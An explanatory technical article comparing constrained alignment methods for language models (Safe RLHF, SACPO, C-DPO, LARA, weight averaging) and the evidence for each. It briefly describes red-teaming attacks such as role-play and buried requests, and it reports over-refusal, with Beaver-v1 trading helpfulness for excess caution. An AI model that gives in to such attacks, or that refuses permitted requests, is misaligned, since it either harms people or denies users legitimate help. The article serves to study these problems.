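Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. In some attacks, the researchers asked for a role-play or for the advantages of something harmful, or buried the harmful request among other instructions. Beaver-v1 would not directly judge officials by race, for example, but it wrote a Python program that did. In other cases, the model refused but gave harmful information in the same answer. Asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined and then discussed suitable weapons. Beaver-v3 refused both requests.

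The overall improvement was large. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human evaluators and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system familiar from chess. The last column below converts the human ratings into the share of comparisons that Beaver-v3 would win against Alpaca-7B on the usual Elo scale:

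| Gain from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | GPT-4 | Humans | Implied win rate (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +244.91 | +363.86 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | +268.31 | +237.98 | 80% |

Measured by the learned scores, the first two rounds mainly reduced cost, while the third mainly raised reward and kept most responses harmless. Dai and colleagues see this as the limit working as intended, with training focusing on helpfulness rather than further safety once the model was safe enough.

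However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm, because the prompts, human labels, scoring models, reference policy and threshold all changed between Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3. Three rounds of ordinary RLHF on the same red-team prompts might also have removed much of the harm. A control run with the same data and a different algorithm would have separated the algorithm's effect from the data's, but Dai and colleagues describe no such run across all three rounds.

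Red-team data can't account for the whole improvement, because cost scores already fell noticeably in the first round, which had no red-teaming. From the second round on, training combined new red-team data with a stricter threshold, so their effects are hard to separate.

The 2.45% figure also depends on the test. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that were not in the training data, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The test attacks came from the same campaigns as the training attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model handles new kinds of attack. It also does not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. All the conversations had a single turn, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation.

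### Is a moving λ better than a fixed weight?

Two comparisons with simpler methods come closer to isolating the algorithm's effect. In one, Dai and colleagues had annotators give each set of first-round responses a single overall ranking, then used those rankings to train a policy with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved a lot, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Because this comparison changes the labels as well as the training method, it tests the effect of separating helpfulness and harmlessness more than the effect of the Lagrange multiplier.

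To test the multiplier directly, Dai and colleagues also trained policies on the fixed combination $r - \nu c$ with seven values of the weight $\nu$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

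This result is slightly puzzling because, in the exact solution, the best policy under a limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight, so a well-chosen $\nu$ should match Safe RLHF. The seven values may have missed the right one, which could lie between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. PPO may also reach a different policy when the weight changes during training, for example if a high weight early on removes harmful behavior and a lower weight later lets helpfulness recover. The seven runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

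*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) provides evidence that the right fixed weight $\lambda$ on the cost score can be enough. The method generates several responses to a prompt and picks the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. On BeaverTails test prompts, values of $\lambda$ below the calibrated one broke the limit on mean cost, and values above it met the limit but gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. The calibrated value was at the boundary between the two. The method doesn't train the model, so this result can't depend on how $\lambda$ changes during training.

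Updating the multiplier $\lambda$ is therefore useful in practice because nobody knows this number in advance. Ji and colleagues tested this in *Safe RLHF-V* with Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. When they kept $\lambda$ fixed, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values made the model produce gibberish. When they let it update, both helpfulness and safety ended near a 70% win rate over the original model, regardless of the starting value.

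*LACONIC* (2026) found a similar pattern when limiting answer length instead of harm. Among three fixed multipliers, small values barely shortened the answers and large values hurt accuracy on mathematics problems. Updating the multiplier during training gave better accuracy with substantially shorter answers.

### A multiplier is only as good as the mean it reads

The update rule uses the average cost score, so an error in that average shifts the limit. A comparison with fixed weights can easily miss this weakness. If the cost model scored responses 1 point too low on average, a threshold of −3 would hold the true mean cost at −2, and $\lambda$ would still settle normally.

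*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) works out how scorer error affects limits on the rates of harmful answers and refusals. If the scorer's average is off and the multiplier settles between its bounds, the true rate misses its target by the same amount in the opposite direction. A larger error can push the multiplier to its maximum or to zero. This holds however well the scorer ranks responses, because it can order every pair correctly and still have the wrong average.

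Han tested the argument on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters and limits of 10% on both rates. The raw scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing, even though real over-refusal was about 2%. In the runs that used one random seed, the rates of harmful answers on adversarial prompts were:

| Control of harm | Harmful answers |
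|---|---|
| No limit | 13.3% |
| Updated multipliers, raw scorer | 12.7% |
| Fixed harm multiplier of 2 | 9.7% |
| Updated multipliers, corrected scorer | 7.1% |

The updated multipliers beat the fixed one only after Han corrected the scorer's average using labelled responses. This comparison used a single seed, so it is weak evidence for the exact ranking. There is better evidence that the correction helps. Over three seeds with the same training method, harm averaged 11.9% with the raw scorer and 6.1% with the corrected one.

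This matters for Safe RLHF because, after the first round, its cost model gave about 15% of responses a score with the wrong sign. Those errors could partly cancel in the mean or all shift it in the same direction, and classification accuracy alone doesn't show which.

Changes to the training algorithm can also stop $\lambda$ from having any effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, has no critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt. Standard GRPO divides their scores by the spread within the group. In Han's experiment, the reward on harmful prompts was one minus the probability of harm $p$, so subtracting the penalty $\lambda p$ gave $1 - (1+\lambda)p$. Dividing by the spread cancels the factor $1 + \lambda$. As a result, $\lambda$ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without affecting the policy, and harm was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for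 standard GRPO with no limit.

The cancellation is complete only when reward and cost measure the same thing, but a milder form of the problem occurs more generally. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), if the scores are added before they are standardised, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of all the other terms. The remedy is to standardise each score separately and then apply the multipliers. Safe RLHF already follows a similar order, estimating separate advantages for reward and cost before weighting them with $\lambda$.

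### Extensions and outside tests

*Safe RLHF-V*, by an overlapping group of researchers, is the most direct extension of the method. Ji and colleagues found training with images much less stable than training with text alone, and ordinary updates of $\lambda$ could make the model collapse, so they put an upper bound on $\lambda$. Their main text gives a linear update with this bound, but the appendix repeats Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, so it is unclear how their runs updated $\lambda$.

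Safe RLHF's initial model was over the limit, and early in training the multiplier $\lambda$ rose quickly to its upper bound and stayed there while unsafe responses became less likely. Then $\lambda$, reward and cost oscillated, with the cost near the limit. Finally the training curves settled and $\lambda$ declined to zero. At that point only the reward and the KL penalty were shaping the policy, which still met the limit.

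Ji and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o comparing each trained model's answers with the original's. A win rate of 50% means no change. Averaged over the benchmarks, the results were:

| Original model | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 73% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 67% | 67% |

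The headline gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness look larger, apparently because they are relative to the 50% baseline. A 67% win rate is 34% higher than a 50% one.

Both qualities improved on every benchmark for all three models, which suggests the approach carries over from text to images. But with LLaVA-1.5, DPO on safety preferences alone had a higher safety win rate than Safe RLHF-V on all five benchmarks. PPO on safety alone reached 95.7% on the group's own BeaverTails-V benchmark, compared with 57.9% for Safe RLHF-V. Some gap is expected, since training under a limit stops rewarding extra safety once average harm is low enough. The size of the gap shows how much safety a developer may give up by treating the limit as sufficient.

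An outside group, Du, Kong and Srikant, tested the released Beaver-v3 without retraining it. Their 2025 paper, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, compared it with their own method and several others based on DPO, all starting from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. Beaver-v3 did best on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, but their method beat it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

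The first result calls for some caution because Du and colleagues scored the answers with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. Beaver-v3 was developed from a policy trained to score well on those same two models, so part of its lead may come from fitting the particular way they score answers. Beaver-v3 had also been through three rounds of new prompts and human labels, whereas Du and colleagues trained on an existing dataset.

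They attribute Beaver-v3's lead to Safe RLHF's greater use of computing resources. Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the policy, while their own method trains two models. Their method fits on a single 96-gigabyte processor, and they say Safe RLHF does not.

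## How does SACPO reach the same goal in two steps?

Wachi and colleagues developed SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation) partly because Safe RLHF needs so much computation. They object that Safe RLHF has to fit two scoring models before it trains the policy, and then adjust the policy and the multiplier λ at the same time. This makes training more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF. SACPO needs neither scoring model and keeps λ fixed. It first trains the policy for helpfulness, then trains the resulting model for safety. Each step took about an hour on a workstation with eight A100 processors.

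They also complain that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers. The extreme form of this problem is *over-refusal*, in which a model turns down requests it could safely answer. The SACPO paper's sample answers include a milder case. Given the claim that "the crime rate of the poor is always high", Beaver-v3 objected that poverty is not a crime, which misses the point. A model trained with SACPO explained that poverty and poor education correlate with crime, but that many poor people never break the law.

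One hand-picked example is little evidence of how often this happens, but Liu and colleagues tested Beaver-v1 on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts. Its mean cost was −11.64, far below the limit of 0. Its mean reward was only 0.39, compared with 1.78 for a Llama 2 model whose only fine-tuning was supervised. Beaver-v1 may therefore have given up more helpfulness than the limit required. However, the two models started from different base models, so Safe RLHF may not account for the whole gap in reward.

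### Splitting the solution into two factors

With SACPO's safety score $g = -c$ and the right multiplier λ, the best policy under the limit is the reference policy multiplied by $\exp\big([r + \lambda g]/\beta\big)$ and rescaled. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the two scores can go into separate factors:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Y(x)} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_r(x)}}_{\pi_r(y \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\right)$$

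The part over the brace, $\pi_r$, is the policy that training for helpfulness alone would produce. $Y(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is Theorem 1 of the SACPO paper.

The right-hand side has the same form as the solution of ordinary RLHF, except that $\pi_r$ replaces the reference policy, $g$ replaces the reward, and $\beta/\lambda$ replaces $\beta$. A second ordinary training run, starting from $\pi_r$ with a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$, therefore reaches the constrained optimum. A larger $\lambda$ makes this penalty smaller, so the safety step can move the policy further from the helpful one.

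The theorem assumes that at least one policy keeps average harm strictly below the limit. Wachi and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because a policy that refuses anything doubtful would usually stay below it.

We can check this result on the earlier two-response example. Response A is helpful but harmful, with reward 3 and safety score −2. Response B is harmless, with reward 1 and safety score +2. The reference policy gives each half the time, $\beta$ is 1 and λ is 0.5. Training for helpfulness multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{3-1} = e^2$, or about 7.4. Training for safety multiplies them by $e^{0.5 \times (-2-2)} = e^{-2}$, which cancels the first factor.

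| Share of response A | Helpfulness first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one step | 88% | 12% |
| After both steps | 50% | 50% |

In theory, the final model is the same whichever step comes first, because multiplication gives the same result in either order. The intermediate model does depend on the order. If training starts with helpfulness, the intermediate model gives the harmful response 88% of the time, which would matter if anyone released it. The same argument extends to several safety scores, such as one for bias and one for privacy, with an extra training step for each.

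### Why the KL penalty has to be the reverse one

The factors separate only because of the kind of KL penalty that RLHF uses. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is known as the *reverse* KL divergence and averages over the responses of the policy in training. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the responses of the reference policy. With a forward penalty, the best policy for a score $s$ is

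$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\eta(x) - s(x,y)}$$

where $\eta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The score is now in a denominator, and $1/(\eta - r - \lambda g)$ does not split into one factor for helpfulness and another for safety.

In the example, a model trained on both scores at once with a forward penalty would still give response A half the time. A model trained in two steps would give it 35% of the time if helpfulness came first, and 65% if safety came first. So with this penalty, the two-step method would miss the optimum, and its result would depend on the order of the steps.

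### DPO or KTO at each step

The theorem lets a developer use existing methods that need no reward model. The algorithm is short:

1. Choose $\beta$ and train the reference policy on helpfulness data, which gives $\pi_r$.
2. Choose λ and train $\pi_r$ on safety data, with $\pi_r$ as the new reference policy and $\beta/\lambda$ as the new penalty.

If the safety step uses DPO, the loss is the familiar one with these substitutions:

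$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the safer response of each pair and $y_l$ the less safe one.

Either step can also use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which does not need pairs. Each training example is a single response marked desirable or undesirable, and such labels are usually cheaper to collect than comparisons. KTO computes the same quantity as DPO, $u = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive if training has made the response more likely. It compares $u$ with a reference point $\nu$, the average of $u$ over the policy's own responses. The loss is

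$$w_+\big(1 - \sigma(u - \nu)\big) \;\;\text{for a desirable response}, \qquad w_-\big(1 - \sigma(\nu - u)\big) \;\;\text{for an undesirable one}$$

with adjustable weights $w_+$ and $w_-$. Training therefore pushes $u$ above the average for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones.

Splitting the training into two steps means that the helpfulness and safety datasets do not need to share any prompts, and one can contain pairs while the other contains single labelled responses. A developer can test the model after the first step and fix problems before starting the second, or skip the first step by starting from a public model already trained to be helpful. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also use the same procedure to make a safe public model less safe.

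### The missing threshold

SACPO takes a reference policy, $\beta$, λ and the data as inputs, but not the threshold $b$. The theorem describes the optimum for the one value of λ that corresponds to $b$, but neither training step finds that value. Wachi and colleagues tried several values of $\beta/\lambda$ and measured how helpful and harmless each resulting model was. They give no value of $b$ for these experiments, so the results show a range of trade-offs but not whether a model met a particular limit.

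The SACPO paper's error bounds show that a poorly chosen λ can make the policy both less helpful and less safe than the optimum.

The limit is also hard to check if the safety step uses DPO. DPO learns only from comparisons, which don't determine the zero point of the score, and it doesn't use the safe/unsafe labels that set the zero in Safe RLHF.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by requiring the trained policy's average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by a set margin. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt raises both averages equally, so the difference between them stays the same. However, this limit can only require the trained policy to be safer than the reference policy, not to be safe by any outside standard.

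### Finding λ by retraining

Constrained DPO, or C-DPO, is the method that Liu and colleagues used to adjust λ according to the measured harm. It starts with a dataset of response pairs and scores every response with a reward model and a cost model. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute $r - \lambda c$ for every response with the current λ.
2. Relabel each pair by drawing a new winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula with these combined scores.
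3. Train a policy on the relabelled pairs with DPO.
4. Sample responses from the policy, measure their mean cost, and raise or lower λ accordingly.

C-DPO takes the harm limit as an explicit input and checks each policy's measured harm against it. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the policy with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

The measurements show why λ is worth adjusting. Training used 15,000 BeaverTails examples, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a limit of 0:

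| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Both C-DPO policies met the limit, but the one trained with λ = 1 had a mean cost far below it and earned almost a third less reward than the one trained with λ = 0.4.

C-DPO is less simple than DPO because it needs both scoring models and a new training run for every value of λ. It also needs response pairs that both models can score, while SACPO can use separate datasets. Wachi and colleagues add that measurements of a language model's average safety are noisy, so repeated updates based on them take a long time and can be unstable.

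### Finding λ before training

The optimal λ can also be estimated without training any policy. Huang and colleagues use the *dual function*, which gives the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach at price λ. For a limit on mean cost, it is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\big([r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)]/\beta\big)\Big] + \lambda b$$

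Its slope at any λ is the limit $b$ minus the mean cost of the best policy for that λ. The curve therefore falls where the mean cost is above the limit, rises where it is below, and is flat where the two are equal. The function is convex, so a search for its minimum cannot get stuck at a false low point.

In the example, $\beta = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the function is

$$D(\lambda) = \log\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{3-2\lambda} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{1+2\lambda}\right)$$

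| λ | $D(\lambda)$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.43 | −1.52 |
| 0.25 | 2.12 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.43 | +1.52 |

The lowest point is at λ = 0.5, the same answer as before. The value there is 2, which is the mean reward of the policy that gives each response half the time. The KL penalty for that policy is zero because it is identical to the reference policy.

The saving comes from the inner average, which runs over the *reference* policy's responses. A developer can sample and score those once, then find the lowest point of the curve with a standard optimiser. Huang and colleagues illustrated this with 128 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored by the cost model released with Beaver-v1. The developer can reuse the scores for other thresholds and values of $\beta$. Once the lowest point is found, the policy needs a single training run on the combined score.

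The estimate of λ depends on the sample containing safe responses. Suppose the reference policy gave the harmless response B only once in 10,000 attempts. The correct λ would then be about 2.8, but a sample of 128 responses would almost certainly contain only A. The estimated curve would be $3 - 2\lambda$, which has no lowest point because it keeps falling as λ grows. The method is therefore least reliable when the reference policy rarely gives safe answers to a prompt.

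### Applying λ without training

Training may be unnecessary once λ is known. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) describes LARA, a method that picks the response with the highest $r - \lambda c$ and finds λ by minimising the same dual function. The slope of that function never decreases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the point where the slope reaches zero. The calibration of λ used 2,000 BeaverTails prompts with 20 responses each, mainly with models of 3 billion parameters.

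According to the paper, λ corresponds exactly to a limit on expected cost when the system chooses among complete responses. This claim seems slightly too strong, because always returning the top response differs from sampling responses with the probabilities in the exact solution. Even the paper treats the method as a heuristic when a system uses the score to choose one token at a time. The correct probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation, and there are far too many to evaluate.

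The choice among 20 responses worked well in practice. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the calibrated values were:

| Threshold on mean cost | λ | Measured mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

λ rises sharply near −4.50 because choosing among a model's responses can't produce a safer answer than the safest one in the sample. Near that point, even a small reduction in mean cost requires almost ignoring helpfulness. Safe RLHF, which changes the model's weights, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in the paper's comparison.

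### Finding λ by averaging weights

Wachi and colleagues propose another shortcut, P-SACPO, which makes new models without further training. It averages the weights of the helpful policy $\pi_r$, which corresponds to λ = 0, and a policy trained for safety with a deliberately large multiplier $\bar\lambda$. The safer policy's share of the average is $q$. A developer can create models with several values of $q$ and test each one.

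The exact solution helps explain why this might work. If we averaged the *logarithms* of the two policies' probabilities with shares $1-q$ and $q$, then rescaled the result to sum to one, we would get

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big([r(x,y) + q\bar\lambda\, g(x,y)]/\beta\big)$$

up to the scaling factor. This is precisely the optimal policy for the multiplier $q\bar\lambda$. In the example, the policies for λ = 0 and λ = 1 give response A 88% and 12% of the time, and the equal mixture gives it 50% of the time, as λ = 0.5 should.

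However, P-SACPO averages the network weights, and log-probabilities are not a linear function of the weights. The averaged network may therefore only approximate the policy for $q\bar\lambda$, so its helpfulness and safety have to be measured. Wachi and colleagues justify the method mainly by its results and by earlier findings that averaging works well for networks that come from the same starting model.

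### How well did SACPO work?

To compare SACPO with Safe RLHF, Wachi and colleagues used the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B and the same data as Beaver-v1, which included more than 30,000 expert comparisons. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B, judging helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts.

They separated the prompts because, in early tests that used red-team prompts for both qualities, GPT-4 rated safe models as more helpful than the researchers did. The LARA experiments later found a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller judge. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness on the same prompts had a correlation of 0.73, while the correlation between learned reward and cost scores was only 0.13. Using separate prompts was therefore sensible, but the helpfulness score gives little information about whether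 a model refuses innocent questions that sound dangerous, because none of the 129 prompts was likely to lead to harmful content.

The table gives the win rates of several models. The third to last column contains the penalty used in the last step, or the share $q$ for P-SACPO:

| Training | Setting | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | – | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
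| DPO, safety only | 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| DPO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| KTO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 0.025 | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| DPO for helpfulness, then KTO for safety | 0.025 | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| DPO for safety, then DPO for helpfulness | 0.025 | 63.8% | 76.1% |
| P-SACPO | $q$ = 0.75 | 76.4% | 76.8% |

Several versions of SACPO beat Beaver-v1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but so did DPO on safety data alone. SACPO's lead in harmlessness therefore seems to come mostly from using DPO on safety comparisons, while the helpfulness step adds about 8 points of helpfulness. Beaver-v1's training limit may also explain part of the gap.

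P-SACPO had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than any model that Wachi and colleagues trained directly in two steps, and only slightly less harmless than the better ones. Averaging the weights seems to do more than approximate an intermediate λ. P-SACPO also did better than an average of a helpfulness-only model and a safety-only model. With equal shares, it reached 78.7% on helpfulness and 65.1% on harmlessness, compared with 75.9% and 61.7% for the simpler average.

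KTO worked for helpfulness but failed for safety. When a KTO safety step followed DPO for helpfulness, harmlessness stayed between 45% and 53% at every setting, about the same as the original model. The step also undid much of the gain in helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuitable for safety training but leave the reason open. The theorem doesn't rule out this failure, because it describes the exact optimum of each step, and training with a particular loss on a particular dataset may not reach it.

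Most of the runs can't show whether the order matters, because the penalties changed along with the order. Only one pair of penalties, 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety, is reported in both orders. Training for helpfulness first gave 62.7% on helpfulness and 79.3% on harmlessness. Training for safety first gave 67.2% and 80.7%, assuming that a duplicated label in the printed results is a misprint. These differences are small enough to be compatible with the theory.

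When the safety step came first and both penalties were 0.01, helpfulness fell to 42.8%, below the original model's, and harmlessness fell to 69.6%. The drop in helpfulness is hard to explain, because a smaller penalty in the helpfulness step should have made the model more helpful. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the model could not represent the optimal policy well, or that DPO did not find it. The very small penalty may also be a cause, since it lets the second step push the policy far from the responses in its training data.

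The appendix reports what Wachi and colleagues call significance tests, in which GPT-4 graded each response three times. The standard deviation of the win rates was at most 1.5 percentage points for every model except the one that had collapsed, where it was 7.4. This shows that GPT-4's grading was consistent, but not that the results would hold for other prompts or a repeated training run. With only 83 prompts, a win rate of 75% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. SACPO's lead of about 11 points in harmlessness over Beaver-v1 is probably real, but differences of 2 or 3 points between versions of SACPO mean little. Wachi and colleagues also tried many settings on the same prompts, so the best of them probably look slightly better than they are.

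Two smaller experiments suggest the method does not depend on Alpaca-7B. Wachi and colleagues repeated the two DPO steps with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on Anthropic's preference data, and with Pythia (6.9 billion) on the Peking University data. In both cases, the helpfulness step made the model considerably more harmful, and the safety step then made it safer than the original. Helpfulness fell slightly for Llama 2 and rose slightly for Pythia.

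## What do these methods guarantee about average harm?

Even if training ends with a mean cost below the threshold, average harm may exceed it once people use the model. Suppose a developer samples $n$ responses from the finished model and scores them with the learned cost $\hat c$, which gives a mean of $\bar c_n$. Let $c^*$ be the true cost, meaning the score an error-free cost model would give. The average harm in use is the measured mean plus three errors:

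$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[c^*] = \bar c_n + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\hat c] - \bar c_n\big)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[c^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\hat c]\big)}_{\text{cost-model error}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[c^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[c^*]\big)}_{\text{change of prompts}}$$

The subscripts "test" and "use" show which prompts each average covers. A separate optimisation question is whether training can bring the mean cost down to the threshold without giving up more helpfulness than necessary.

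Dai and colleagues prove no theorem about average harm, so the evidence for Safe RLHF comes from their experiments. Later papers prove theorems about optimisation, sampling and, under strong assumptions, cost-model error, but none of these theorems covers a change of prompts.

### Is there always a right value of λ?

The Lagrangian method works only if the best policy for some λ also solves the constrained problem. The *Slater condition* ensures this by requiring at least one policy to have an average cost below the threshold by some margin $\xi > 0$. SACPO's Theorem 1 assumes this condition.

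A policy's *penalised reward*, $R(\pi)$, is its mean reward minus its KL penalty. The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is never below the highest penalised reward among policies that meet the limit. For any such policy, the term $-\lambda(\mathbb{E}[c]-b)$ is zero or positive, so the Lagrangian is at least $R(\pi)$. $D(\lambda)$ is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, so it is also at least $R(\pi)$. *Strong duality* means that the minimum of $D$ equals the highest penalised reward among policies that meet the limit. In the two-response example, both are 2.

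Strong duality holds under the Slater condition because the problem is convex. Choosing at random between two policies gives a third policy whose mean reward and mean cost are weighted averages of theirs, and whose KL penalty is no higher than the weighted average of theirs. Wachi and colleagues take the duality result from earlier work on constrained Markov decision processes, and Huang and colleagues state it for their own version of the limit.

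The Slater condition also limits how large the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ can be. Let $\bar\pi$ be the policy that stays below the threshold by $\xi$. Since $D(\lambda^*)$ is a maximum over all policies, it is at least $R(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi$. By strong duality it also equals $R(\pi^*)$, the penalised reward of the best policy under the limit. Therefore

$$0 \le \lambda^* \le \frac{R(\pi^*) - R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

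In the example, if $\bar\pi$ always gives the harmless response B, its mean cost is −2, so $\xi = 2$, and its penalised reward is $1 - \log 2$, or about 0.31. The bound on λ is then $(2 - 0.31)/2 = 0.85$, and the true value is 0.5. The bound gives a search for λ a finite range. When no policy can beat the limit by much, $\xi$ is small and the range is wide. This fits the earlier experiment with choosing among 20 responses, in which λ rose from 1.66 to 17.37 as the threshold approached the lowest mean cost the method could reach.

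### From all policies to one network

A developer can choose only from the policies that a particular network can produce with some setting of its weights. The network may be unable to produce a mixture of two of these policies, and if so, the argument for strong duality fails.

Suppose, in the example, a network could produce only two policies, one giving the harmful response A 88% of the time and one giving it 12% of the time. If λ is below 0.5, the first policy has the higher Lagrangian value, and its mean cost is +1.52. If λ is above 0.5, the second policy has the higher value, and its mean cost is −1.52. No λ gives a mean cost of 0. The lowest value of the dual function is 1.67, but the second policy, the only one that meets the limit, has a penalised reward of 0.91. The difference of 0.76 is the *duality gap*. A training loop that adjusted λ would keep switching between the two policies.

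Real networks are far more flexible than this, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, bound how much the restriction can matter. They define a *parameterisation gap* ν such that, for any policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ν of it on every prompt, counting both the summed differences in response probabilities and the difference in KL divergence from the reference policy. The duality gap is then at most proportional to ν. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which applies similar constraints to models that write database queries, gives a similar result and adds that there is no duality gap when the parameterisation gap is zero.

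A small duality gap doesn't yet ensure that the trained policy meets the limit. For this, Zhang and colleagues compare the optimal policy $\pi^*$ with $\hat\pi$, the best policy the network can represent when λ is set to $\lambda^*$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{2L\,(M + \beta + M\lambda^*)\,\nu}$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute value of either score, after subtracting the limit from the harm score, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which the slope of the dual function can change. Since $\pi^*$ meets the limit, the right-hand side also bounds how far the average harm of $\hat\pi$ can exceed the limit.

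With plausible numbers, the mean cost could still exceed the limit by up to 6.0. The slope of the dual function changes at a rate equal to the variance of cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If the standard deviation is at most 3 and β is 0.1, then $L$ is at most 90. Taking $M = 10$, $\lambda^* = 1$ and $\nu = 0.01$ then gives the bound of 6.0. Because the bound depends on the square root of ν, reducing it to 0.6 requires a ν of 0.0001.

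A network with 7 billion weights can't closely match every conceivable policy on every prompt, so ν is probably large if we take its definition literally. Zhang and colleagues consider a small ν reasonable because large networks can approximate very general functions and aligned models stay close to the reference policy. Presumably the network only needs to match policies near the optimum, which is much easier. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the method is sound in principle than for calculating a safety margin.

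Du and colleagues prove bounds on how much reward their own DPO-based method can lose and how far its average harm can exceed the limit, but the proof assumes that the method can choose from all possible policies. They leave the case where it can choose only policies that a neural network can represent to future work, because the problem may then no longer be convex.

### Does training find it?

Strong duality describes the right λ and the best policy for it, but doesn't guarantee that a training algorithm will find them. The simultaneous updates in Safe RLHF can oscillate, so the last policy's average harm may be well above or below the limit.

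Zhang and colleagues update the policy and λ in turn rather than simultaneously. Their method starts with the λ that Huang and colleagues compute before training, then repeatedly retrains the policy, measures its safety and adjusts λ. If every retraining found the best weights and every measurement were exact, λ would converge to its optimal value for the network. For the more realistic case of noisy measurements and imperfect training, they analyse the best policy produced during the run, which may not be the last one. The developer therefore still has to measure the candidates and pick one.

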